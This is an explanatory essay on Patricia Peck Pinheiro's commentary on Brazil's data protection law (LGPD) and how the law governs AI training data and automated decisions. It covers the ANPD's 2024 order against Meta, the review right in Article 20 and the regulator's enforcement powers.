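# Patricia Peck Pinheiro on Brazil's data protection law and artificial intelligence

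## The author, the law and her commentary

Patricia Peck Pinheiro is a Brazilian lawyer who specialises in digital law, which covers the internet, software and electronic records. She wrote an article-by-article commentary on the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD, Law 13.709/2018), Brazil's general law on the use of personal data. She also sat on the first council of outside members to advise the ANPD, the country's data protection regulator.

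The LGPD is relevant to artificial intelligence because developers train many AI systems on personal data, and companies and public bodies use such systems to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. Pinheiro's commentary is one practitioner's interpretation of the law. How useful it is for questions about AI depends on what the law covers and how far she applied its articles to AI systems.

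### Practice, teaching and the advisory council

According to a short CV published by Serpro, the Brazilian government's data-processing company, Pinheiro has a degree and a doctorate from the University of São Paulo and has been a guest researcher at the Max Planck Institute and Columbia University. She has also been a guest teacher at Coimbra and taught cybersecurity at the Brazilian Army's intelligence school. She has coordinated a postgraduate course in innovation management and digital law at FIA, a Brazilian business school. She taught herself to program at 13. She wrote the textbook *Direito Digital* ("Digital Law"). Her books on digital law number twenty according to the author's note to the first edition of her commentary, *Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2018), while the Serpro CV gives a total of twenty-five books, including those she co-wrote.

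Peck Pinheiro is mainly a practising lawyer. According to IR Global, a network of advisory firms that she joined, she founded Peck Advogados in 2004, and the firm has worked for more than 1,500 corporate clients. A CV in TRE-CE's *Curso sobre a Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* (2020), an electoral court's file on a training course, lists her as head of digital law at another firm, PG Advogados. She now leads Peck Advogados again. Legal 500, a directory of law firms, says the firm regularly handles LGPD compliance, litigation and data breaches, and is knowledgeable about AI. Chambers, another directory, says the firm often works for pharmaceutical companies, banks and education businesses, and provides some clients with their data protection officers.

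The firm also sells advice on AI. Chambers' *Firm Profile* (2025), a text supplied by Peck Advogados, lists studies of the legal risk of AI projects, audits of algorithms and chatbots, and analysis of algorithmic bias among the firm's services. In it, the firm also claims to have written the first legal opinion on the use of facial recognition, in 2018.

This interest could favour either a strict or a lenient reading of the LGPD, because a strict one creates work for lawyers who advise on compliance and a lenient one suits the banks and drug companies that pay those lawyers. The interest is clearest where she recommends audits or risk studies, which her firm sells.

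She served on the CNPD, the national council that advises the ANPD. The CNPD's *Relatório de Atividades 2022* (2022) lists her among the full members as Patrícia Peck Garrido Pinheiro, the name Best Lawyers also uses for the lawyer at Peck Advogados. The president of Brazil began appointing this first council in August 2021, with 23 full seats and two-year terms. The council can propose guidelines for national policy, suggest actions to the ANPD, hold hearings and commission studies, but it cannot make rules or punish anyone.

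Pinheiro coordinated the council's working group on education, as a fellow member recorded in Data Privacy Brasil's *Prestação de Contas Mandato 2021 2023* (2023). The group completed thirteen pieces of work in 2022. One was a proposal for a national data protection day, which went into a bill. In another, the group led the council's advice to the ANPD on the legal grounds for using children's data.

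The council had four other working groups that year, on national data protection policy, the ANPD's regulatory agenda, international data transfers and the public sector. None of the five was about AI. Her seat is therefore good evidence of her standing in the field and her familiarity with the regulator, but not of her views on AI. Those appear in what she wrote and said under her own name, including testimony to the Senate in 2023.

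### What the LGPD regulates

Brazil's legislators borrowed heavily from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2024* (2024) even describes the LGPD as "based almost entirely" on it. The LGPD came into force in September 2020, and its penalties in August 2021. In 2022 Congress amended the constitution to make the protection of personal data a fundamental right.

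The definitions in Article 5 determine most of the law's reach. Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable natural person, such as a name, a taxpayer number or a location history that could be traced to one individual. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, a narrower class that covers data on racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinion, health or sex life, membership of a union or of a religious, philosophical or political organisation, and genetic or biometric data.

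The data subject is the person the data are about. The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A controller may hire an operator, such as a cloud company, to handle the data on its behalf. Processing is any operation on personal data. Article 5 gives about twenty examples, including collection, storage, classification, evaluation, extraction and deletion.

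Before processing personal data, a controller needs one of the legal bases listed in the law. Article 7 lists ten for ordinary personal data. Consent is the best known, but a controller can also rely on others, such as a legal obligation or a contract with the data subject. The most flexible is legitimate interest, which applies when the controller's purpose is lawful and concrete and the data subject's rights do not outweigh it. Article 11 has a shorter list for sensitive data that does not include legitimate interest.

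A legal basis alone does not make the processing lawful. The controller must also follow the principles in Article 6. It must have a specific purpose and tell people about it, use only the data that the purpose requires, keep them accurate and secure, and not use them to discriminate unlawfully or abusively. From these principles follow more practical duties:

- to keep records of processing operations (Article 37)
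- to write an impact report, an account of the processing, its risks and the safeguards, when the ANPD asks for one (Article 38)
- to appoint a data protection officer (Article 41)
- to report security incidents that could cause significant harm (Article 48)

Data subjects can ask to see their data, have errors corrected and, in some cases, have the data deleted. A controller that breaks the rules may owe compensation and faces administrative penalties, including fines of up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per infringement.

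### Why the law covers AI without naming it

The law firm Demarest points out in *As leis de proteção de dados como vetores de salvaguarda* (2022) that neither the LGPD nor the GDPR expressly mentions artificial intelligence, though both have provisions on automated decisions. The LGPD applies to AI because what people do with AI systems falls under its definitions.

Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which customers will repay a loan. The customers' repayment histories are information about identifiable people, so they are personal data, and the customers are data subjects. The bank is the controller because it decides why and how to use the histories. Assembling the histories and training the model on them are operations on personal data, so both count as processing, and the bank needs a legal basis for them even if it has not yet used the model to make a decision.

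Suppose the bank then applies the finished model to a new applicant, whose records may never have been in the training set. This is a further act of processing. If the bank refuses the loan on the model's output alone, it has made an automated decision. *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions* (Furtado, 2025) summarises Article 20 of the law as guaranteeing the right to request a review of decisions that rest solely on automated processing. Congress later amended the article but kept this right.

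The regulator reads the law the same way. In 2024 the ANPD opened a consultation on AI, and *AI and Automated Decision Review Brazil survey* (2025), from the app developers' association ACT, includes an English version of the questions. In its introduction to them, the ANPD stated that the LGPD's principles and rights apply whatever technology the controller uses, and gave AI systems as its example. An ANPD official took a similar line in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* (Lobato, 2026), which reported that AI was already a main concern of the agency's enforcement and regulatory staff, regardless of what happened to the AI bills in Congress.

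According to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026), a committee of the lower house approved a bill in August 2026 stating that data protection rules also apply to the data that AI systems use, though the committee vote does not change the law. Nothing in Article 5 of the LGPD makes an exception for machine learning, so the bill would most likely spell out what the LGPD's definitions already imply. It would do so in a different statute, the Marco Civil da Internet, which is Brazil's framework law for the internet.

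The LGPD does not cover every use of AI. It does not apply to a model that forecasts river levels from gauge readings, because the model uses no personal data. Anonymised data also fall outside the law, unless someone could reverse the anonymisation with reasonable effort. Article 4 excludes processing solely for public security, national defence or criminal investigation, which exempts some of the most contested uses of AI, such as facial recognition by the police. Foreign developers are still subject to the law under Article 3 if they collect the data in Brazil or offer their service to people there. The law's definitions leave open whether a trained model itself contains personal data once the developer has deleted the training set.

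### The commentary in three editions

The full title of Pinheiro's commentary is *Proteção de dados pessoais: comentários à Lei n. 13.709/2018 (LGPD)*. Saraiva published editions in 2018, 2020 and 2021. All three open with short introductory chapters, then go through the law article by article.

Pinheiro completed the first edition of *Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2018) on 14 September 2018, only a month after the date of Brazil's data protection law (LGPD). Brazil then had no data protection regulator, because President Michel Temer had vetoed the articles that would have created one, and the law was two years from taking effect. She had no Brazilian rulings or guidance on the LGPD to comment on, but she could draw on the European model, and one of the eight introductory chapters compares the LGPD with the GDPR. The others cover the international background and the law's structure, terms,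 scope, principles and penalties, and the last is a compliance checklist for organisations.

Law 13.853 of 2019 amended the LGPD and gave the regulator, the ANPD, a basis in statute. In the second edition of *Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2020), Pinheiro added a chapter on the amendments and another on the ANPD, and she commented on the new articles about the ANPD and its council. The third edition (2021) has a new opening text and the same sequence of chapters, two of them much longer.

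| | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text closed | 14 September 2018 | 11 February 2020 | 28 February 2021 |
| Introductory chapters | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Chapter on amendments | none | 10 pages | 10 pages |
| Chapter on the ANPD | none | 8 pages | 14 pages |
| Comparison with the GDPR | 6 pages | 6 pages | 6 pages |
| Compliance checklist | 6 pages | 6 pages | 14 pages |
| Comments on the articles | 68 pages | 78 pages | 80 pages |
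| Chapter or section headings that name AI | none | none | none |

Most of the book's growth between 2020 and 2021 came from the compliance checklist and the chapter on the regulator, while the comments on the law's articles gained only two pages. That fits the author's practice and a book for people who have to make an organisation comply with the law.

None of the three editions has a chapter or section on AI. The closest heading is Article 20, on automated decisions. In every edition the entry for Article 21 begins one page after the entry for Article 20, so Pinheiro gave Article 20 about a page each time, even after Congress had amended it. She may mention AI in her comments on particular articles, but the headings show that she followed the order of the statute and did not treat AI as a separate problem.

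Pinheiro finished the 2021 text before the LGPD's penalties applied, before the first CNPD took office, and about twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made the use of personal data to train chatbots a matter of public dispute. Anything she wrote in these editions about consent, necessity or automated decisions therefore predates that dispute.

Her reading of the LGPD on AI appears in two kinds of text: the commentary, including passages quoted in theses and articles, and her own articles, interviews and Senate testimony. The commentary is more systematic, but her later statements matter more for generative AI.

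## Using personal data to train AI: legal basis, minimisation and transparency

Before training a model on personal data, a developer has to work out whether the LGPD applies to the data, what the training is for, which legal basis permits it, how much data the training needs and what to tell people. The answers are mostly in Articles 5 to 14. Pinheiro covers those ten articles in about twenty pages of the third edition of her commentary, with about one page on Article 10, which deals with legitimate interest.

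The next year, Pinheiro dealt with AI more directly in *Artificial intelligence and data protection* (2022), written with Battaglini, which compared how the European Union and Brazil regulate AI through data protection law. Freire, Pinto and colleagues (2026) cited this article in *Implicações do uso de inteligência artificial à proteção de dados pessoais*, a review of twelve studies. They cited it for the point that AI can make people identifiable from data that did not identify them before, and for a concern, shared by two of the other studies, about the indiscriminate use of personal data to train AI. The review is a second-hand account of her views and does not report whether she prefers consent or legitimate interest.

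### Personal or anonymised data

Whether data count as anonymised depends on how much effort it would take to reverse the anonymisation. Article 12 requires that effort to be assessed using objective factors such as cost, time and the technology available.

The point about identifiability matters for that last factor. Freire and colleagues summarise Pinheiro and Battaglini as arguing that varied datasets and growing computing power help AI systems link records and recognise patterns, so data that seem impersonal in isolation can become personal. If that is right, a developer has to assess what someone could learn from all the columns of a dataset together, not just from each one separately, and repeat the assessment when the tools improve.

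Deleting names is therefore rarely enough to take data outside the LGPD. A developer that replaces each name with a random code and keeps the key has only pseudonymised the data. The LGPD still applies because the developer can link the records to people, although a thief who steals the records without the key learns less.

### Purpose, consent and legitimate interest

Article 6 forbids later uses of the data that are incompatible with the stated purpose, so the wording of the purpose matters. "Improving our services" is too vague for anyone to check, while "training a model that suggests products to our customers" is specific enough. The developer also needs that precision later, because whether data are necessary depends on what they are for.

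A private developer will usually choose between two of the legal bases in Article 7, consent and legitimate interest. The contract basis seldom fits, since a company can usually fulfil a contract, such as an order for shoes, without training a model on data from the sale.

Consent must be free, informed and unambiguous. Under Article 8, the controller must be able to prove consent, general authorisations are void, and people can withdraw at any time, free of charge and by an easy procedure. Under Article 9, consent is also void if the controller gave misleading information or did not explain the processing clearly beforehand. These conditions suit a company that recruits volunteers to record their voices for a speech model, but a developer that copies millions of web pages has no practical way to ask the people who appear on them. In either case, if someone withdraws consent, the developer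 can leave their record out of the next training run, but the current model has already been trained on it, and the LGPD does not spell out what should happen to that model.

A controller that relies on legitimate interest needs no permission but must meet more conditions. Lima and Augustini, in *O caso ANPD v. Meta*, divide the test into three parts: the controller or a third party must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary to achieve it, and the data subject's fundamental rights must not outweigh it. Article 10 also requires the interest to arise from a concrete situation, and the controller to use only strictly necessary data and make the processing transparent.

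Whether a controller can rely on legitimate interest depends largely on what people could reasonably expect when they handed over their data. Lima and Augustini would judge this from the relationship between the person and the controller, the nature of the data and the setting in which the controller collected them. The case for legitimate interest is therefore strongest when a company already holds the data and the new use is close to the old one.

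Three kinds of data need more care:

- **Sensitive data.** With legitimate interest unavailable, the developer needs specific, highlighted consent or one of the other grounds in Article 11, such as a legal obligation or fraud prevention, and few of these fit commercial training. The article also covers processing that reveals sensitive data and could harm the person.
- **Public data.** Under Article 7 the controller must respect the purpose, good faith and public interest that justified making the data available. People who publish their own data give up the consent requirement but keep their other rights.
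- **Children's data.** Article 14 requires any processing to serve the best interests of the child or adolescent.

### An illustration: a retailer's recommendation model

A retailer that wants to train a model on its customers' purchase records, so that its website can suggest products, could plausibly rely on legitimate interest. Article 10 gives promoting the controller's own activities as an example, and most customers would expect a shop to use its records of what they bought there, though not to sell those records to an outside company for training a chatbot.

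If the retailer is unsure whether a field passes the minimisation test, it can train the model with and without that field, and drop the field if including it doesn't improve the suggestions.

| Field | Use for suggesting products | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| Name, taxpayer number, email, payment card | None | Removes them |
| Customer number | Groups one person's purchases | Replaces it with a random code |
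| Product and quantity | Essential | Keeps them |
| Date and time | Shows seasons and repeat purchases | Keeps only the week |
| Delivery address | May show regional tastes | Keeps the state if tests show a benefit |
| Date of birth | Identifies customers under 18 | Removes their records, then the field |
| Medicines and religious items | Useful, but can reveal health or belief | Removes these purchases |

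The remaining records are still personal data, because the retailer could match a purchase history against its sales database. It therefore owes customers a notice. Applied to this case, Article 9 requires the notice to state:

- that the retailer uses purchase histories to train a model that suggests products
- how it does so, and for how long
- who the retailer is and how to contact it
- whether it shares the records, for instance with a cloud company, and why
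- what each company handling the data is responsible for
- what rights customers have and how to use them, including how to object

The retailer does not have to publish its source code, because Articles 6 and 9 protect trade secrets. Article 20 separately requires it to explain individual automated decisions.

### The Meta case

The ANPD applied these rules to a far larger dataset in 2024. That May, Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train generative AI on Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos and videos but not private messages. The change took effect on 26 June, and the consumer institute Idec (2024) complained to the ANPD the same day that the training was open-ended and had no specified purpose or consent from users.

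On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop using personal data to train AI. The order covered all of Meta's products and extended to people who did not use them, according to Campos Thomaz's *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data for Meta AI* (2024). Idec put the fine for disobeying the order at 50,000 reais a day.

FPF's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, traces the reasoning to a vote by Miriam Wimmer, one of the ANPD's directors. She gave four reasons:

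- **Legal basis.** Posts and photos can reveal a person's politics, religion or sexuality, and legitimate interest does not cover sensitive data. For the rest of the data, people who had posted for friends and family, sometimes years earlier, could not have expected Meta to train AI on their posts.
- **Transparency.** Meta told European users about the change by email and in its apps. Brazilians had to find it in the privacy policy.
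- **Objection.** Opting out took eight steps in Brazil, the last of which was a form that asked for a justification. Lima and Augustini report that Europeans needed three clicks.
- **Children.** Meta had not shown how the training served the interests of children and adolescents, or what protected them from its risks.

The ANPD made these findings of potential violations under an emergency procedure. In *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024), Data Privacy Brasil welcomed the order as consistent with the LGPD and the rules of administrative procedure.

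Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider the suspension, but the regulator refused on 10 July because Meta had given neither dates for its proposed safeguards nor evidence that they were in place. On 30 August the ANPD accepted a fuller plan and lifted the suspension. Meta agreed to notify users at least 30 days before the new processing, explain it more clearly, and give users and non-users a shorter route to the opt-out form. It also promised to pseudonymise data in the pre-training phase and guard against re-identification. Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024) reported that the notices began on 3 September.

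The ban remained for people under 18. FPF points out that the decision did not specify how Meta would comply with it. Filtering by the age on the account would miss the many pictures of children that parents post. Lima and Augustini say that training on the data of children and adolescents requires parental consent, but FPF says that legitimate interest remains possible if the processing serves the child's best interests. Article 14 expressly requires parental consent only for children, a narrower group than everyone under 18.

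The August decision left open the main legal question, the use of legitimate interest for AI training, which the ANPD said it would examine in the continuing inspection. Better notices and a shorter form answered the ANPD's complaints about transparency and how users could object, and they may change what users expect from now on. But these changes do not make sensitive data any less sensitive, so the first of Wimmer's reasons remained as strong as it was in July.

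Neither analysis reports a comment by Pinheiro, and her commentary and 2022 article both predate the case. Her concern about indiscriminate use is consistent with the July order, but it is too general to show what she would think of the August terms.

### Whether large models can pass a necessity test

Large models generally improve with more data, and their developers cannot tell in advance which page or post will help. A rule that permits only the minimum necessary data therefore seems either to forbid such models or to place no limit on their training data. The ANPD made this problem the first question of its AI consultation and collected the answers in Technical Note 12/2025 (ANPD, 2025).

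Part of the answer is that the test limits only personal data, and a model can need large amounts of text without needing the phone numbers in it. Vainzof, Boava and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Dados pessoais para o desenvolvimento econômico, tecnológico e a inovação*, a report for the CNPD. The group, which did not include Pinheiro, argued that the LGPD should not be read as an obstacle to innovation, but still recommended collecting only necessary data and, where possible, anonymising or pseudonymising them, especially for AI training.

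Synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records, could further reduce the need for personal data. Freire and colleagues cite experiments in which facial recognition systems trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data outperformed those trained on real data alone. But synthetic data could not fully replace real data, and results from facial recognition may not carry over to language models.

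Filtering also has limits. A program can delete taxpayer numbers, but a post about a neighbour's illness may identify the neighbour without naming anyone. And if the stated purpose is a model that can do almost any task, almost any data will be relevant to it. The objection seems right to me in substance but aimed at the wrong principle, because the problem starts with a purpose too broad for Article 6.

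A necessity test can be used to decide which personal details go into such a model, but not to set a reasonable limit on the size of the dataset.

The concern that Freire and colleagues draw from Pinheiro and Battaglini still holds despite this objection, because a dataset can be very large without being indiscriminate. To address it, a developer would have to show which sources it left out, which fields it removed and what it tried before using real people's data. The ANPD was still raising the issue in 2026, when its note on the chatbot Grok listed the intensive use of personal data in training among the sources of new risks to rights under the LGPD.

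### Whether legitimate interest gives developers too much room

Critics of legitimate interest can point out that the developer weighs its own interest against other people's rights, usually in private and before those people have heard of the project. Meta's conduct supports this criticism. It relied on legitimate interest without notifying Brazilians directly, required eight steps to opt out, and changed course only after the ANPD intervened.

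The right to object is also weaker than it looks. Article 18 lets people oppose processing that does not rest on consent, but only where the controller has failed to comply with the LGPD. Meta's planned opt-out was more generous, since Reuters described it as letting users reject the use of their data for training. Another developer could argue that the law does not require it to offer the same option.

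CIPL's *Legitimate Interests for Data in AI Training* (2025) argues that legitimate interest can be the right legal basis for training AI under the GDPR. This argument does not bind the ANPD, but it is relevant to Brazil because the LGPD draws heavily on the GDPR.

Consent may not protect people better than legitimate interest in practice. Lima, who wants a strong right to object, has herself written about the "myth" of consent to privacy policies, which users accept with a click. Consent would also be unworkable for non-users whose faces and names appear in other people's posts. Under legitimate interest, the developer must at least justify the processing, whether or not users accept a policy.

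Freire and colleagues take from Pinheiro and Battaglini the principle that the benefits of AI must not come at the expense of fundamental rights. This principle does not settle the dispute, because Article 10 already contains a version of it and both sides can accept it while disagreeing about how much a given use of data harms people.

Developers' freedom depends more on how sensitive data is defined. If every photo that might hint at someone's religion is sensitive, as the July order against Meta suggests, legitimate interest is almost useless as a legal basis for training on social media posts. If Article 11 applies only when the processing itself reveals the religion and could harm the person, developers have far more freedom. The retailer in the illustration can avoid the problem by removing a few product categories, but a company that trains on public posts can't, and the ANPD may later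 find that it had no legal basis for much of its dataset.

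## The right to have an automated decision reviewed

Article 20 of the LGPD applies after training, when a company uses a model to decide something about a person. It gives that person the right to a review of the decision and to an explanation. It no longer requires a human to do the review. Congress wrote that requirement into the law in August 2018, and two presidents removed it within a year.

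### What a person can ask for

The right to review covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and affect the person's interests. The article expressly includes decisions that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality. That wording suggests that giving someone a credit profile can itself be a decision, even before a bank acts on it.

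Article 20 applies to a spreadsheet formula that rejects every applicant below a certain income as much as to a neural network. Brasscom (2025), an association of technology companies, asked the ANPD to distinguish between complex systems, AI systems and AI models before regulating. The distinction would matter in a rule about AI, but it makes little difference under Article 20, because the right to review depends on whether a person took part in the decision.

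"Solely" is harder to interpret. The more sensible reading is that a decision falls outside Article 20 only if a person had the information and authority to decide otherwise, as when a loan officer studies the application and can overrule the model. If confirming three hundred refusals a day without opening a file also counted, any company could avoid the article by hiring someone to click a button.

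Silva and Cruz point out that the right to an explanation is in the article's first paragraph. On request, the controller must give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, subject to commercial and industrial secrecy. If the controller withholds information on that ground, the second paragraph lets the ANPD audit the processing for discriminatory aspects.

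The audit is a limited safeguard. The ANPD can choose whether to carry one out, and the audit checks for discrimination, not whether the company decided the person's case correctly. The article also does not set a deadline for the review or specify what the reviewer must examine.

### How the human reviewer disappeared

The August 2018 text gave people the right to have automated decisions reviewed "by a natural person". In December, President Temer deleted those words through Provisional Measure 869, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress converts it into law. Congress converted it into Law 13.853 of 2019 and restored human review in a new third paragraph. This version was more flexible because it required the ANPD to regulate human review according to the nature and size of the organisation or the volume of its processing.

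President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph in July 2019. In his veto message, he argued that human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of startups, and would harm credit analysis and the supply of credit. The paragraph allowed the ANPD to take a company's size into account, so the objection about startups was weak. His concern about credit was more serious, because large banks also make a great many automated decisions.

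Congress upheld the veto later that year. Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD* concluded that another machine could now do the review. Sardinha (2022), in *Direito à informação e à revisão de decisões informatizadas*, also treats the veto as ending mandatory human review. The remaining text still allows a company to use a human reviewer.

Pinheiro wrote the first of her three editions before this change, when the article still required review by a natural person. Congress had upheld the veto by the time she finished the second, and the third covers the same amended text. If a later comment of hers described review without a human, it would reflect the new law and would not by itself show that she had changed her mind.

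The tables of contents show where she discusses Article 20 but not whether she welcomed or regretted the veto. They provide no evidence of whether her position on human review changed.

### An illustration: a refused loan

Suppose a customer asks a bank for a loan of 20,000 reais. The bank's model gives her 540 points, the cut-off is 600, and the system sends a refusal that no employee has seen. She asks for an explanation and a review, and the bank replies that its scoring method is a trade secret.

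| Step | What the customer can demand | What the bank can demand or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal arrives | Access to her data and correction of errors | Proof of her identity |
| She asks for an explanation | The criteria and procedures, in clear terms | It can withhold what is genuinely a trade secret |
| She asks for a review | A reconsideration of the refusal | It can choose a human or an automated reviewer, and need not lend |
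| The bank cites secrecy | Attention from the ANPD, once she has complained to the bank without success | It can defend its claim to secrecy |
| The ANPD considers an audit | Nothing further: she can ask for an audit but cannot compel one | It can't use secrecy to block an audit for discrimination |

The bank's secrecy claim should not end the matter at the second step. The bank may have good reason to hide the weights in its formula, since a competitor could copy them and applicants could exploit them, but it has much less reason to hide that a debt registered in March counted against her. That fact is about her, and she needs it to tell whether the bank made a mistake.

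How much the review helps her depends on what went wrong. If the debt belongs to someone else with the same name, the bank can delete it and run the model again. Her score might rise to 630, and no human judgment would be necessary. If the bank reruns the model without checking the debt, it hasn't really reviewed anything, and she gets 540 points again.

Or perhaps all the data are correct, but she is a seasonal worker and the model treats her irregular income as a sign of trouble. Running the model again on accurate data won't help. She needs a reviewer, human or not, that can consider facts the model has no field for.

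An audit would help her only if the problem were discrimination, for example if the model gave lower scores to applicants from certain neighbourhoods whose repayment records were as good as everyone else's. It would not correct an isolated error in her file, but she could go to court over that, which the LGPD also allows. If the bank used her record in Brazil's positive credit register, the law on that register separately entitles her to know the main criteria of the risk analysis and to request a review of an exclusively automated decision.

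### How the European rule differs

Schlottfeldt compares Article 20 with the corresponding provisions of the GDPR. The Brazilian article covers more decisions, but the European provisions give people a stronger remedy.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Article 20 of the LGPD has no such restriction. A Brazilian company with a legal basis for the processing can automate the decision, and the person can request a review afterwards.

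In the contract and consent cases, the GDPR also gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view, and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The refused customer could therefore insist on human intervention in Europe but not in Brazil, although Brazilian law might let her challenge a lesser decision, such as the loss of a discount, that did not meet the European threshold.

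Brazil and the EU also treat trade secrecy differently. The GDPR's access rules entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. In such cases, Article 20 of Brazil's law provides for an audit for discrimination, which may not tell the person anything new.

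### What the ANPD's consultation found

The ANPD's consultation on AI ran from November 2024 to 24 January 2025 and drew 124 responses. Half came from individuals, 25% from private companies, 22% from non-profits and 3% from public bodies. Seventy respondents answered on behalf of someone who processes personal data, so controllers' interests had more weight than the share of companies suggests.

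Technical Note 12/2025, the ANPD's April 2025 summary of the answers, is a good guide to the arguments but rarely counts how many respondents held each view. It lists the possibility of human review among the agreed requirements of Article 20, but the obligation to provide it among the disagreements. Respondents apparently favoured human review as an option but disagreed over whether it should be mandatory.

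They broadly agreed that a person who merely endorses the algorithm's result does not take a decision out of Article 20. They disagreed about much of the rest:

- **Affected interests.** Some wanted review only for high-risk decisions with legal or similar effects, which would bring in the European threshold. Others objected that the article contains no such limit. Targeted advertising was a disputed case.
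- **Intermediate decisions.** Two respondents wanted the right to cover automated steps that influence a later decision, with the controller responsible for identifying them. Others answered that such steps have no effect on anyone.
- **Generative AI.** Some argued that a language model only predicts the next word or phrase and so decides nothing.
- **Trade secrets.** Respondents disagreed about what counts as one. Some proposed audits to test whether a claim of secrecy was true, which would go further than the audit for discrimination in Article 20.

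The dispute over intermediate steps matters most for credit. If one company calculates a score and a bank follows it almost automatically, each can say that the other made the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it. Article 20 refers to decisions that define a credit profile, which gives Brazilian courts a textual reason to reach the same result.

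The argument about generative AI rests on a confusion between a model and its use. A company that lets a language model reject job applications has automated a decision, however the model works internally, even though the same model decides nothing about anyone when it drafts a poem.

Respondents agreed that people need an explanation of the reasoning behind a decision more than of its technical workings. Some thought it enough to disclose the data collected and the purpose, while others wanted full information. Under the first option, the refused customer would learn only that the bank used her payment history to assess risk, which she could have guessed.

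### Whether a second machine can do the review

One argument for a human reviewer is independence, because a second model trained on the same records for the same purpose will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. A person can also hear an explanation that the system's designers did not foresee. Some people hold that anyone who suffers a serious decision is owed a hearing by another human being, even one who is no more accurate than the system.

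Opponents told the ANPD that human review is expensive, particularly for companies that designed their processes to run without people, and that reviewers have their own biases and tend to trust the machine's answer. They also argued that the legislature deliberately left human review out of the law, so the regulator should not bring it back. One respondent warned that even discussing human oversight could create expectations with no basis in the LGPD.

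The argument that reviews cost too much is weaker than it looks, because a company has to review only the decisions that people challenge. If a bank refuses a million applications a year, 1% of those customers ask for a review, and each review takes fifteen minutes, the reviews take 2,500 hours a year, which is less than the work of two full-time employees. The burden would be much heavier for a free online service that makes billions of small decisions about its users, which is a reason to make the duty depend on how serious the decision is.

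The point about bias is harder to answer, because a tired employee who sees the model's score first may just confirm it. Some respondents therefore proposed conditions for an effective review, including a deadline and an impartial, qualified reviewer with access to all the relevant information.

Technology has also weakened part of the case for human review. Language models can now read a letter about seasonal income and compare it with bank statements, so a person is no longer always needed to consider unforeseen facts. Independence and the claim to be heard by a person are still good reasons for human review.

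After the veto, it is difficult to read a general duty of human review into Article 20. But the article still grants a review, and a review must be able to reach a different result. Some respondents who rejected mandatory human review accepted that the controller must consider the person's arguments. On that reading, a second automated system is lawful if it checks the data, takes the objection into account and can reverse the decision. If no available system can do this, the company needs a human reviewer. Some respondents favoured a similar compromise, in which a human reviews complex or contested cases.

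Pinheiro can't be placed firmly on either side of the debate over human or automated review. Her general principle about fundamental rights, as Freire and colleagues report it, counts against a review that changes nothing. It doesn't specify who should carry out a meaningful review, so a supporter of careful automated review could accept it.

### The rule that has not followed

The consultation had not led to a rule on Article 20 by November 2026. The progress report for the first half of the year, *Balanço Agenda Regulatória* (Machado and Vieira, 2026), still listed guidance on interpreting the article as an aim of the regulator's AI project. In November, Queiroz (2026) reported in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* that the agency's first president was leaving with essential LGPD regulations unfinished.

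A rule on the review of automated decisions may be years away. In September 2026 the ANPD (2026) invited comments on its draft plans for 2027 and 2028. It would conduct an impact analysis in the first half of 2028 and a public consultation in the second half, about four years after the first consultation, but it has set no date for final approval. The topics would include fair procedure, controllers' duties to explain, and criteria for possibly requiring human intervention, so the agency evidently does not think the veto settled the question.

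A separate rule on data subjects' rights, due for approval in the first half of 2027, would standardise procedures and deadlines, including those under Article 20. Banks may therefore know the deadline for answering a request well before they know whether a person must answer it.

ABES (2025), the software companies' association, published an agenda urging the ANPD to regulate AI cautiously, and only where an LGPD provision cannot apply until the agency acts. Article 20 arguably does not meet that condition, since people can already request a review. But Freire and colleagues conclude that the lack of clear definitions limits the rights to explanation and review and could undermine the law in practice. According to the draft agenda, courts, including higher ones, have already begun to interpret the right, in cases such as disputes over ride-hailing apps.

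## The regulator's role in overseeing AI

The ANPD can already question a controller about an AI system, order it to stop processing data and punish it under the LGPD, without waiting for a rule on automated decisions. How often it does so depends on its staff, budget and priorities, which Pinheiro discussed in her testimony to the Senate in August 2023.

### What the ANPD can order

Suppose a chain of clinics trains a model on patients' records to predict who will miss an appointment, and patients complain. The ANPD can ask the chain which data it used and on what legal basis. It can also demand an impact report, which under Article 38 must at least describe the types of data, how the controller collects and secures them, and its analysis of its safeguards. Article 10 repeats this power for processing based on legitimate interest, so a developer relying on that basis to train a model should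 have a report ready.

Lobato reported that Jorge Fontelles, from the ANPD's enforcement staff, told a seminar in 2026 that an organisation's report must reflect what it actually does. A report copied from a template is therefore not enough.

In urgent cases the ANPD can suspend the processing before it finishes investigating, as it did with Meta. After a full procedure, it can choose among the penalties in Article 52:

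- a warning, with a deadline for putting things right
- a fine of up to 2% of the company's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per infringement, or a daily fine under the same cap
- publication of the infringement
- blocking or deletion of the data
- suspension of the database or the processing for up to six months, renewable once
- a partial or total ban on processing

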